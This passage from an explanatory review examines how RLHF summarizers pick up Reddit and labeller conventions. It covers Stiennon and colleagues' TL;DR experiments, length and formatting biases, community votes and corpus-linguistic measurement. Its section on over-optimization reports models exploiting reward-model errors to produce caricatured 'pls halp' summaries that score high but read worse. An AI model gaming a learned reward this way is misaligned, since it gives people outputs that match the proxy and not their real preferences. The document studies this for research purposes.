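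The researchers considered the first summary inaccurate, since she never quite says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. They considered the second accurate but too narrow. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. If labellers in general split four to three, the gap in scores would be 0.29, and a $\beta$ of 0.05 would multiply the first summary's relative probability by about 315. The model would then almost always favour coverage over accuracy, even though labellers were closely divided over which matters more.

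The 48-token limit had a similar effect. Concision came fifth, so using the whole allowance to add facts was likely to help a summary more than hurt it. According to OpenAI's account of the project, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length.

### Results on Reddit posts

The researchers called models that had been through the preference stage "feedback models". Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the posters' TL;DRs 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, the figure was about 70 per cent, and 45 per cent of its summaries received the top mark for overall quality, about twice the share for the posters' TL;DRs. The feedback models improved most in coverage, but also in accuracy and coherence.

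Longer summaries can cover more, so Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from length. They fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' preferences from the summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths. With equal lengths, the larger feedback model's 70 per cent fell to about 65. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The feedback model also remained ahead within each range of summary lengths.

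Part of that third is a real change of convention, since posters keep TL;DRs short for readers who have the post. The adjustment for length shows that the model did more than write longer summaries, but the extra length may still have been useful.

At temperature zero, the feedback models' summaries also overlapped slightly less with the posters' TL;DRs than the supervised models' summaries did, although labellers preferred them. The smaller feedback model copied more of its two-word sequences from the posts than its supervised version did (53 per cent compared with 49), while the larger one copied fewer (46 per cent compared with 49).

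None of these measurements shows what happened to particular conventions, but the paper includes summaries of three more r/relationships posts. All three posters ask for advice. One forgot to give a work schedule to an intimidating boss, one can't tell whether a girl considers him her boyfriend, and one has a boyfriend who spends his time on a video game instead of his doctorate. The two feedback models wrote six summaries of these posts, all in the first person and all ending with a question. Only two of the three posters' own TL;DRs end with a question.

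For the post about the boss, the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model incorrectly wrote that the poster had been scheduled for the wrong week and ended "What do I do?" It scored 3 out of 7. The feedback model of the same size scored 5. It correctly wrote that the poster was not on the schedule, but it kept the convention of closing with a request for advice, "What can I do to redeem myself?" Three posts are far too few to measure a trend, but the result is expected from the instructions, since the purpose of each post was to ask for advice.

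### Too much optimization

Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier reward model to train a series of models with different values of the penalty $\beta$, then asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with the posters' TL;DRs. Moderate training improved the summaries. When the researchers reduced the penalty further, the predicted scores kept rising while labellers' actual preferences fell, and eventually a higher predicted score meant a worse summary. OpenAI found that the best summaries scored about as high as the top 1 per cent of the posters' TL;DRs.

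Some of the worst examples come from a model whose divergence reached about 250. In one post, a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to start gymnastics. The over-optimized summary calls him a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, uses three question marks in a row, swears and ends with "pls". Summaries of other posts, including ones about a broken fridge, a password left on a work computer and a roommate's rent, follow almost the same template, and several end with "pls halp". The researchers note that the summaries still give the rough gist of the posts.

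These summaries resemble a caricature of Reddit, with slang, pleas for help and swearing that the posters' own TL;DRs for the same posts mostly lack. A possible reason is that, as $\beta$ falls, probability in the optimum shifts to the highest-scoring texts, including those that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. The reward model was trained on comparisons of Reddit-style summaries, so its mistakes could easily involve exaggerated versions of that style. But the examples don't show which features raised the score, and the misspelled phrases that recur from post to post are not conventions of any community.

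### Transfer to news

A model that has learned to summarize should do better on other kinds of text than one that has mainly learned to write TL;DRs. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having labellers score the Reddit-trained models' summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The last column gives the estimated rise in a model's score when its summaries are 100 characters longer.

| Model with 6.7 billion parameters | Average length in characters | Quality (1–7) | Increase per 100 characters |
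|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted with examples | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| Supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Supervised on Reddit, then preference stage | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |

The feedback model was fine-tuned without any news, yet it scored nearly as high as the model trained on news highlights. The preference stage must have taught it something that applies beyond Reddit. The supervised Reddit model scored lower than the base model, which suggests that training on TL;DRs did some harm. But the base model's prompt contained examples of good summaries, while the Reddit models received only the article and the label "TL;DR:". Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the supervised one scored slightly higher than the base model (4.26 against 4.11).

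Length could explain part of the difference here too. The feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer than the supervised Reddit model's. Lengthening the supervised summaries to match would raise their score from 4.41 to 4.59, based on how that model's scores rise with length. Shortening the feedback model's summaries instead, based on that model's own rate, would lower their score from 5.25 to 4.83. Length therefore explains between a fifth and a half of the difference, depending on which model's rate is used.

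The same problem affects comparisons with summaries written for news. At 175 characters, the news-trained model would score about 4.94, which puts the feedback model ahead. OpenAI also reports that the feedback model beats CNN and the Daily Mail's own highlights when length is equal. But estimating the highlights' score at 175 characters from how their own scores change with length gives about 5.35, slightly more than the feedback model's 5.25. The feedback model wins that comparison only at greater lengths, which it rarely produced because of the Reddit task and its 48-token limit.

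The printed examples suggest that the most obvious Reddit conventions were not the main problem on news. In one article, an airline removed a crying toddler and her parents from a flight. The two summaries of it differ in coverage. The supervised Reddit model wrote one sentence about the family's removal after the girl became unhappy, which scored 4. The feedback model added the family's account and the airline's defence, and its summary scored 6. Neither summary uses "I" or asks for advice. A news article gives little reason to do either, so even the supervised model apparently used these conventions only where they fitted the text.

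### Generalisation and diversity in a later test

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment using Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The feedback model again did better than the supervised model on both Reddit posts and news, and best-of-N with 16 candidates did better than either. But the performance of all three dropped by a similar amount from Reddit to news. On this evidence, the preference stage improved the summaries in both genres without making the model noticeably better at adapting to a new one.

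The reward model transferred well to news, apparently better than the supervised model that wrote the summaries. It matched labellers' choices in 75.8 per cent of Reddit comparisons and 71.6 per cent of news comparisons, and labellers also agree with one another less often about news. Kirk and colleagues concluded that best-of-N did worse on news because the supervised model wrote weaker candidates.

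A small check against human judgement makes the news result less certain. GPT-4 preferred the feedback model's summaries to the highlights 24 per cent of the time and the supervised model's only 8 per cent. Human labellers who looked at summaries of the same 25 articles preferred each model's 30 per cent of the time. With so few articles, the difference could be chance, but GPT-4 may also have overstated the feedback model's advantage.

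Kirk and colleagues also trained smaller models only on r/relationships and tested them on the other subreddits. At the largest size they tried, models trained with feedback still beat supervised ones. However, the researchers scored the outputs with a reward model trained on the same labellers' comparisons, so the test mostly shows that the features those labellers liked carried over.

To measure diversity, the researchers had the models write 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The feedback model's summaries of any one post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning, than the supervised model's. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but only slightly. A model would produce this pattern if it had stopped joking or if it opened every summary in the same way, so we can't tell from these measurements which conventions were lost.

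When Kirk and colleagues then raised the KL penalty, they found less variety and generally worse summaries. They had expected the change to restore some variety, as the formula for the optimum also predicts, because a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its supervised version. The formula is therefore better at predicting which way a clear preference pushes a convention than how varied a trained model will be.

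### Comparisons since 2025

Researchers have since argued about whether reinforcement learning (RL) itself generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or only seemed to because it had better data. In 2025, Chu and colleagues summed up their experiments as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that these experiments used synthetic tasks and that later comparisons varied widely in their conditions. Many of those comparisons also tested whether a model kept its old abilities, not whether it could apply new ones more widely.

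*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can match or exceed reinforcement learning when the training data is suitable. More recently, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same budget of sampled solutions to reasoning problems and found that they generalised equally well. Supervised fine-tuning did better when its data also came from a careful mixture of sources. Larger datasets helped partly because they included rare ways of solving a problem.

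These studies use problems with checkable answers, and a TL;DR has no single correct version, but they are still relevant to interpreting the summarization results. Stiennon and colleagues' feedback models learned from about 65,000 quality judgements that the supervised models never received, so the gap between 61 and 43 per cent reflects different information as well as different training methods. Hou and colleagues' findings make it more plausible that supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen summaries would have closed much of that gap.

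The amount of supervised training also matters, because the preference stage can only re-weight outputs that the model still has some chance of producing. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared models at different points of supervised training on mathematics. The most heavily trained model put almost all its probability on a single next token, with an entropy of 0.024 compared with 0.184 for a moderately trained model, but it solved only slightly more problems on the first attempt. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes related findings that models from early in supervised training are better starting points for reinforcement learning.

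For a summarizer, heavy supervised training could make a third-person TL;DR so unlikely that the model never writes one during the preference stage. Even if labellers preferred the third person, their preference would then have no effect, because training can reward only the summaries that the model writes. Stopping supervised fine-tuning early won't prevent the model from learning a convention, but it may make the convention easier to change in the preference stage.

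## The conventions that voters and labellers bring

A model trained on people's judgments of text can pick up the judges' habits, whether they vote on Reddit or compare summaries for pay. It can also generalize wrongly from the particular posts they judged.

### A needless question

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be better. In one test, they took posters' TL;DRs from r/tifu, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end, which should have lowered the score. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the unaltered TL;DR in only 34.3 per cent of pairs, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it in 74.5 per cent.

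The mix of posts probably explains the smaller model's mistake. More than half of the supervised training posts came from r/relationships, and the posts that labellers saw were probably similar. In an advice forum, a closing question often serves the purpose of the post, and labellers were told to reward that. A reward model that favoured closing questions regardless of the post would be right about most of these posts and wrong about those from r/tifu. The larger model apparently learned that the value of a question depends on the post, although it still preferred the needless question about a quarter of the time.

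Stiennon and colleagues don't report what labellers would have chosen in these pairs, so some labellers may have liked the extra question too. The question also makes the summary longer, and the reward models had a bias towards length. To measure this bias, the researchers had labellers improve summaries with small edits. Other labellers, who didn't know which version was edited, then compared the two. The table shows how often each judge preferred the improved version.

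| Judge | Edits that shortened the summary | Edits that lengthened it |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 76.2% | 88.6% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 63.6% | 86.8% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 66.0% | 89.2% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures for edits that shortened the summary, 62.6 per cent for the larger reward model and 76.4 per cent for labellers.

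Labellers also favoured the longer edits, by about 12 percentage points, and they may have been right, since adding a missing fact often helps more than cutting a phrase. The gap was roughly twice as large for both reward models. Labellers and the larger reward model differed less in ordinary comparisons. When both summaries came from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, labellers chose the longer one 56.9 per cent of the time and the larger reward model 60.3 per cent.

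Because the two reward models were about equally biased towards length, that bias can't explain why the larger one did so much better on r/tifu. But a larger model isn't better at penalising every kind of padding. Another test compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller model scored the single title higher in 84.6 per cent of pairs, and the larger one did so in only 58.4 per cent.

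### Labellers who rewarded copying

An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, shows what can happen when labellers and researchers want different things. The researchers trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 60,000 choices made by labellers at Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news.

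Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the posters' own TL;DRs 96 per cent of the time, but they also preferred the first three sentences of the post to the TL;DRs 97 per cent of the time. This worried the researchers, who concluded that the kind of quality they had in mind was not what labellers were judging.

The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. When they checked 30 of the model's summaries of Reddit posts, 26 were accurate. A supervised model, which often paraphrased badly, produced 8 accurate summaries out of 30. Copying is also easy to check, because a labeller who recognises a sentence from the post doesn't need to think about whether it is true. The researchers suspected that some labellers worked this way to save time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) likewise warns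 that people under time pressure may judge by superficial features. This habit would come from the work of labelling rather than from Reddit.

Some of the preference may have been reasonable, however. TL;DRs often leave out context, and the model could use up to 75 tokens, enough for two or three full sentences from the post. The researchers didn't always agree among themselves either. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers made the same choice about 60 per cent of the time, and a researcher and a labeller did so 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choices.

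### Training labellers to agree with researchers

Stiennon and colleagues tried to close this gap. The earlier project had collected judgements continuously while the model trained, so the researchers often discovered careless work only after the reward model had learned from it. The new project sent comparisons in large batches, which left time for checks. It also paid labellers by the hour, so they had less reason to hurry.

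New labellers began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room and discussed disagreements in video calls.

On pairs of summaries from a small supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. The margins of error were 2 and 4 points respectively, so the difference may be due to chance. Random choices would agree half the time. Across all the training comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73 per cent of the time.

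The new labellers also judged copying differently, and summaries that only copied sentences from a Reddit post did poorly with them. The training and the new instructions probably explain part of this change, but the TL;DRs had also changed, because the researchers now filtered them by length. For news articles, the new labellers still preferred the opening sentences to the highlights.

Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed. A high agreement rate can therefore come largely from people talking until they share a standard, as members of a discourse community do. Such agreement doesn't show that readers outside the group would make the same choices.

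Of the 21 labellers who answered an optional survey reported in the paper, 62 per cent were women, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent were Filipino. About 43 per cent were in their twenties, nobody was 60 or older, and about 85 per cent had a university degree. The published answers don't show how many used Reddit, and 21 people are too few to connect any preference with a particular background.

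### Overused words

Less is publicly known about the labellers behind commercial chatbots, so *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) recruited 201 people in India as stand-ins. They chose between short scientific abstracts, some with words such as "delves" and "underscores" and others without them.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence that feedback encourages such words. The researchers found words that Llama Instruct, which was trained with human feedback, uses considerably more often than Llama Base, which was not. When they asked people to compare texts containing many of these words with texts containing few, people preferred the texts with many.

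This makes it plausible that labellers' choices taught the model to overuse the words, but the participants were not the people whose judgements trained Llama. Models like Llama Instruct usually go through supervised fine-tuning as well, so some of the words could have come from demonstrations. The study also doesn't show whether the participants' preferences came from their backgrounds or from the task. People may like different words when they compare two texts quickly than when they read one for its content. If so, hiring different labellers won't change much.

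### Familiar text

Labellers may also prefer whatever sounds familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier evidence that people tend to choose responses that are more probable under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this tendency, because as the reward model becomes more accurate, it also learns the tendency more accurately.

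Even a very slight preference among labellers for familiar wording could matter. Suppose that, before training on labellers' choices, a model is three times as likely to produce one wording of a summary as another, and that labellers choose the likelier wording 51.4 per cent of the time. With the KL penalty at the strength Stiennon and colleagues used for their main models, training that fully optimised its objective would make that wording nine times as likely as the other. The effect resembles sampling at a lower temperature. But a base model's probabilities reflect the web as a whole, so this preference would probably favour ordinary prose over Reddit's in-jokes.

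The summarization data contain only weak signs that labellers prefer familiar wording. When labellers compared two summaries from the supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, they chose the one to which this model assigned the higher probability 54.3 per cent of the time. For two summaries from the feedback model, the figure was 47.3 per cent. However, longer summaries usually have a lower probability, so the labellers' preference for length could have hidden a preference for familiar wording.

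Uniform output doesn't always come from labellers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises research in which preference training reduced variety while supervised fine-tuning preserved it. But it also describes a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, that researchers traced to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A model can learn such a pattern by imitation, without anyone preferring it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's output less or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

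### Formatting and public chatbot votes

Visitors to public voting sites, often called arenas, compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares such votes with two research datasets, MultiPref and PRISM. Structured formatting was relevant in 71 per cent of the arena comparisons, 47 per cent of MultiPref's and 20 per cent of PRISM's. For bold and italic text, the figures were 60, 31 and 2 per cent. Arena votes therefore give a model many more chances to learn a preference for headings, lists and bold text, but the figures don't show whether voters liked them.

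Most preferences were about equally strong in all three datasets, but those for politeness, harmlessness and ethics were exceptions. People in the other two datasets favoured more polite answers, but Arena voters did not appear to. Arena voters also showed little preference for answers that were less harmful or raised ethical considerations. This may reflect what people were asking about as much as who they were, since PRISM concentrates on questions about values, where politeness and ethics are more likely to matter.

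Most public datasets don't identify the people who made each choice, so researchers can't tell whether many labellers share a preference or a few busy ones hold it strongly. MultiPref does identify them, and *BA-DPO* (2026) uses 30,847 of its judgements, from 227 people, to study biases towards length and formatting.

*BA-DPO* also includes a test with artificial labellers given known biases for or against answers signed with certain groups' names. The starting model signed with each group's names equally often, so any bias in the trained model must have come from the preference stage. Comparing Llama Base with Llama Instruct can't isolate that stage in the same way.

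### Votes within a community

Reddit users judge one another's writing when they vote, and developers can collect those votes without hiring anyone. But people don't always vote for the most informative reply. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses votes and moderators' decisions as evidence of what communities value. It notes that the top comments on r/Jokes are further jokes rather than explanations of why a joke is funny. A model trained on those votes would learn to reply to a joke with another joke.

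Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, tried to separate the features that win votes in 13 subreddits. They studied six dimensions, including politeness, formality and humour. The method has three main steps:

1. One model places each comment on a scale, for example from serious to humorous. It learned from pairs of comments in which GPT-4 had picked the funnier one, and a comment's place on the scale depends on how often it wins such comparisons.
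2. Another model predicts a comment's votes from its text, the title of the post and the time. The researchers trained one of these for each subreddit.
3. A language model rewrites each comment to be more or less humorous while keeping its meaning. The change in predicted votes is then an estimate of how much the subreddit likes humour.

In the paper's illustration, rewriting "ty!" as "thank you" raises a comment's formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and its predicted vote score from 2 to 5. Both versions express thanks, so the method attributes the higher prediction to formality.

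Given two comments from the same subreddit, the vote predictor picked the one with more votes about 74 per cent of the time on average. Its accuracy fell to 66 per cent without information about timing, and to 62 per cent with only the comments' text. Votes therefore depend a good deal on when and where a comment appeared, and a model trained on raw votes may rate a comment as well written when it was only well timed.

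The subreddit r/askscience bans jokes, and the main text of the paper reports that serious comments win the most votes there. Surprisingly, an appendix shows that voters in r/askscience like humorous comments considerably more than voters do in two related subreddits, one of which is r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience. Park and colleagues suggest that a comment that is funny but still obeys the rules is usually a very good one.

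Moderation could produce the same result. If moderators remove most jokes, the vote predictor trains mainly on the good ones that survive, and may learn to predict high scores for humour in general. Nobody on r/askscience voted on the rewritten comments, so their scores are only predictions. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but they show that a community's rules and its votes can conflict.

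Park and colleagues also followed people who posted in more than one subreddit. When these people moved from r/askscience to r/shittyaskscience, their comments became more humorous by about a third of the scale, as well as ruder and less formal. These habits apparently depend more on the subreddit than on the individual, so a dataset of votes depends on where people voted as well as on who they are.

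### Naming the community

If communities prefer different things, combining their votes may produce answers that suit none of them well. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested in *COMPO* whether telling a model the name of the subreddit would help. They collected more than a million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. They counted a comment as preferred if it appeared later than another comment on the same post but had at least twice as many votes. This rule corrects for the extra time that earlier comments have to collect votes.

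The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the preferred comments, then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They trained with and without the subreddit's name in the prompt, and asked GPT-4 which answer would get more votes in that subreddit.

The first two columns of results show how often the model with subreddit names beat the same kind of model without them. The last column compares the model given a random subreddit's name with the same model given the right one. A result of 50 per cent is a draw.

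| Topic | Names, supervised training only | Names, with preference training | Random name against the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 49.6% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 50.0% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 55.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 50.4% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 52.2% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Giving the model a community's name made little difference after supervised training, except in history, but it helped in every topic after preference training. Supervised training uses only comments that did well, while preference training also uses comments that did worse on the same post, which may make it easier for the model to learn what each community dislikes. Giving the model the wrong name made its answers worse, so it was using the name to adapt to the community.

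The gains from subreddit names are modest, partly because it is often clear from a question where it came from. Kumar and colleagues found that the names helped less when another model could easily guess the subreddit from the question. The names helped their reward models even less, raising accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

People who judged a sample of the answers preferred the model with names 46.5 per cent of the time and the model without them 37.1 per cent; the rest were ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6 against 27.6 per cent, and results for the history subreddits were mixed. The researchers couldn't recruit enough real members, so they looked for people who resembled them. Only 58 per cent of these judges used the subreddit at least occasionally, and the others browsed it for a few minutes before judging.

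### Learning from what a community accepts

Many communities have no usable record of which of two replies their members prefer. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose using the replies that a community already accepts. A separate model turns each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings have similar numbers. To score a new reply $x$, the method finds the 150 most similar conversations in the community's past and measures how close $x$ is to the replies $x_j$ that people gave there:

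$$s(x) = \log\left(\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right)$$

A reply scores highly if it resembles many of the replies that people gave in similar conversations. The setting $\sigma$ controls how quickly the influence of a past reply fades with distance.

Gerard and Volkova first tested the new method on seven subreddits where the votes were known. It gave the higher score to the reply with more votes in 57 to 72 per cent of pairs, depending on the subreddit, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for a reward model trained on votes. The new method did better when voters agreed more strongly.

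The past replies in this test included both winning and losing replies, without labels. A high score therefore meant that a reply was typical of the community, not that people had voted for it. The result suggests that Reddit voters, like paid labellers, tend to favour what is typical.

The researchers then applied the method to eating-disorder support communities and to Russian-language groups that document a conflict. They trained a model on pairs of replies, treating the high-scoring reply as preferred and the low-scoring one as rejected. Language-model judges preferred its replies to those of a model fine-tuned on the same communities' text in 53.8 to 57.6 per cent of comparisons. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives 58.8 per cent instead of 53.8 for the eating-disorder community on Reddit.

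Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this method pushes the model towards the most typical replies, so it probably strengthens a community's conventions, including harmful ones. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge this danger, which is serious in communities about eating disorders, and say that developers would have to filter the data or add other safeguards. They don't consider the method suitable for a general-purpose model.

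### Whose judgement defines the task

Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labellers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves, and they measured a labeller's accuracy by agreement with a researcher. The experience with copying supports this approach, since labellers with less guidance had rewarded it when the researchers didn't want it. Votes can't replace a definition of the task either, because voters reward timing and jokes as well as good answers, and they can see the whole discussion.

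A developer's definition still leaves room for disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that people who share the same values can understand a word such as "helpful" differently. Even the researchers who wrote the summarization instructions disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the comparisons.

Gerard and Volkova object that outsiders may misjudge what is appropriate in a community. A question about weight loss, for instance, needs a different answer in a medical forum than in a peer-support group. Kumar and colleagues argue that pooling everyone's preferences serves an average user who may not exist. The clear preference for answers adapted to r/Conservative fits their argument.

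But members of a community don't all agree. Votes come from active members, not from people who only read or who have left. Moderators decide which comments remain, and an organised group can distort the vote count. Gerard and Volkova therefore treat acceptance as a description of what happens in a community, not as proof that its members approve. Kumar and colleagues add that a model tuned to one community may reinforce its stereotypes and alienate members who disagree with the majority.

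Stiennon and colleagues accept part of the case against developers. They write that researchers' judgements should probably not be the standard for tasks where people disagree about good behaviour, and that developers should involve members of affected groups in defining good behaviour and hire them as labellers. This would give a community a considered say in that definition, which it doesn't have when developers only collect its votes.

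"Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes what makes a good summary as fairly simple to determine, but regular readers of r/tifu and outsiders may want different summaries of the same story. Who should judge depends on who will read the output. If a model writes replies for a subreddit, its members should have the most say. But members may be poor judges of summaries for people who will never see the post, because they already know the forum and can guess what is missing. The notes labellers wrote before seeing the post are better evidence in that case, since they show what a reader understood from the summary alone.

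## Measuring imported conventions with corpus linguistics

The few summaries that Stiennon and colleagues print can't show how often their models write in the first person or end with a question, or which stage of training is responsible. Linguists who compare registers answer questions like these with multidimensional analysis, a standard method that Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to language models.

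### How multidimensional analysis works

Biber measured 67 features in texts from 23 registers. Most of the features were grammatical, such as contractions, past-tense verbs and nouns. A program labeled the grammatical role of each word and counted each feature per 1,000 words.

Nouns are far more common than contractions, so the next step puts all the features on the same scale:

$$z_{if} = \frac{x_{if} - \mu_f}{s_f}$$

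Here $x_{if}$ is the rate of feature $f$ in text $i$, $\mu_f$ is the average rate across all texts, and $s_f$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies. A value of 2 is equally unusual for nouns and for contractions.

Factor analysis then finds features that tend to rise and fall together. It treats each text's standardised rates as the result of a few underlying factors:

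$$z_{if} \approx \sum_k \lambda_{fk} F_{ik}$$

$F_{ik}$ is the position of text $i$ on factor $k$, and the loading $\lambda_{fk}$ measures how strongly feature $f$ depends on that factor. If contractions and first-person pronouns had loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor and zero on the others, their correlation across texts would be about 0.56.

The mathematics doesn't explain why the features occur together, so a linguist has to interpret each factor. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, give the example of past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns. Both are common in stories and rare in legal contracts, so Biber interpreted the factor they share as narrative. He named six such factors, or dimensions.

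| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, like conversation | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract information | Non-abstract information |
| 6 | Elaboration while speaking | Integrated information |

The researcher scores a new text on a dimension by adding the standardised rates of the features with positive loadings and subtracting the rates of those with negative loadings. Later studies usually reuse Biber's dimensions instead of running a new factor analysis, so that their scores are comparable with his.

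### A worked example

Suppose a chatty post and an encyclopedic article are each 500 words long. The post contains sentences such as "I don't know what to do, and I think my boss hates me." A typical sentence in the article is "The construction of the harbour led to a rapid expansion of trade." The table gives invented figures for five features of the first dimension. Private verbs, such as "know" and "think", describe thoughts and feelings.

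| Feature | Average (standard deviation) | Post | Article | Post, standardised | Article, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns per 1,000 words | 30 (25) | 90 | 0 | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| Contractions per 1,000 words | 14 (20) | 44 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| Private verbs per 1,000 words | 18 (10) | 34 | 6 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Nouns per 1,000 words | 180 (35) | 138 | 250 | −1.2 | 2.0 |
| Average word length in letters | 4.5 (0.4) | 3.9 | 5.1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

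The first three features count towards involved writing, and the last two count against it. The post scores 2.4 + 1.5 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 1.5, or 8.2, and the article scores −6.6. A real analysis uses many more features, but the arithmetic is the same. The score describes only style, so a post that scores 8.2 may be clear or confusing.

### Reddit and very short texts

Counts like these are unreliable in a short text. A 22-word TL;DR with one "I" has about 45 first-person pronouns per 1,000 words, and a second "I" doubles the rate. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) treats the counts as stable from about 400 tokens. The TL;DRs that Stiennon and colleagues kept have 24 to 48 tokens, so a researcher would have to combine 9 to 17 of them to reach 400. Combining TL;DRs of the same type from the same subreddit would distort the style least, because a mixture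 of jokes and requests for help would have an average style that no poster uses.

Length also affects style. Aatu Liimatta found that words such as "I" are most frequent in the shortest comments of most subreddits, so a TL;DR may differ from its post partly because it is short. A fair comparison therefore needs other short texts, such as one-sentence summaries written for outsiders.

Nieth and colleagues applied Biber's features to longer Reddit texts, using stories from r/WritingPrompts, where users write fiction in response to one another's suggestions. The stories written by people scored higher than those of the models tested on Biber's fourth dimension, which measures overt persuasion. On the narrative dimension, some models scored lower than people, and others scored about the same or higher.

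The method also misses several of the conventions that matter most in TL;DRs. It can count questions but doesn't record whether they come at the end, and it can't detect a joke or a missing fact. The poster who ate the whole anniversary dinner despite feeling unwell could have added that detail to the TL;DR without changing its grammar much. A low score for involved writing therefore doesn't show that a summary makes sense to an outsider.

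### Base and tuned models

Most studies of models compare base models with instruction-tuned ones, which developers have trained further to answer questions and follow requests. This training usually includes both supervised fine-tuning and a preference stage, so these comparisons show their combined effect.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started with 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, speech and film scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text, gave models the first and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They compared each continuation with the second passage on 66 of Biber's features. After they removed texts for which any model had refused or given an unusable answer, 8,290 remained.

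The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as the second half of "He packed a towel, hoping to make a good impression", 2 to 5 times as often as people did. They also used nominalizations, which are nouns such as "development" made from verbs or adjectives, about 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. GPT-4o used agentless passives, such as "the towel was packed", about half as often as people. The base versions of Llama 3 were much closer to human rates on all three features. Tuned models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people, so this kind of training would presumably reduce the swearing in TL;DRs.

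Larger models did not write noticeably more like people than smaller ones did. A classifier given only the grammatical counts could usually distinguish people's texts from models' texts, but it often confused two sizes of the same model. A simpler classifier, which adds up the evidence from each feature separately, distinguished tuned models' texts from people's with more than 90 per cent accuracy. For base models, its accuracy was only about 75 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the base models' texts also differed from people's, though less obviously.

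Milička and colleagues used a similar design with 16 models and Biber's six dimensions. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British English, and compared its continuation with the writer's own. People's style also drifts within a text. On the first dimension, the later parts of these texts scored 1.5 lower on average than the opening parts. The researchers allowed for this by dividing the model's average shift on each dimension $d$ by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts:

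$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta}_d}{\mathrm{SE}_d}, \qquad B = \sqrt{\sum_d b_d^2}$$

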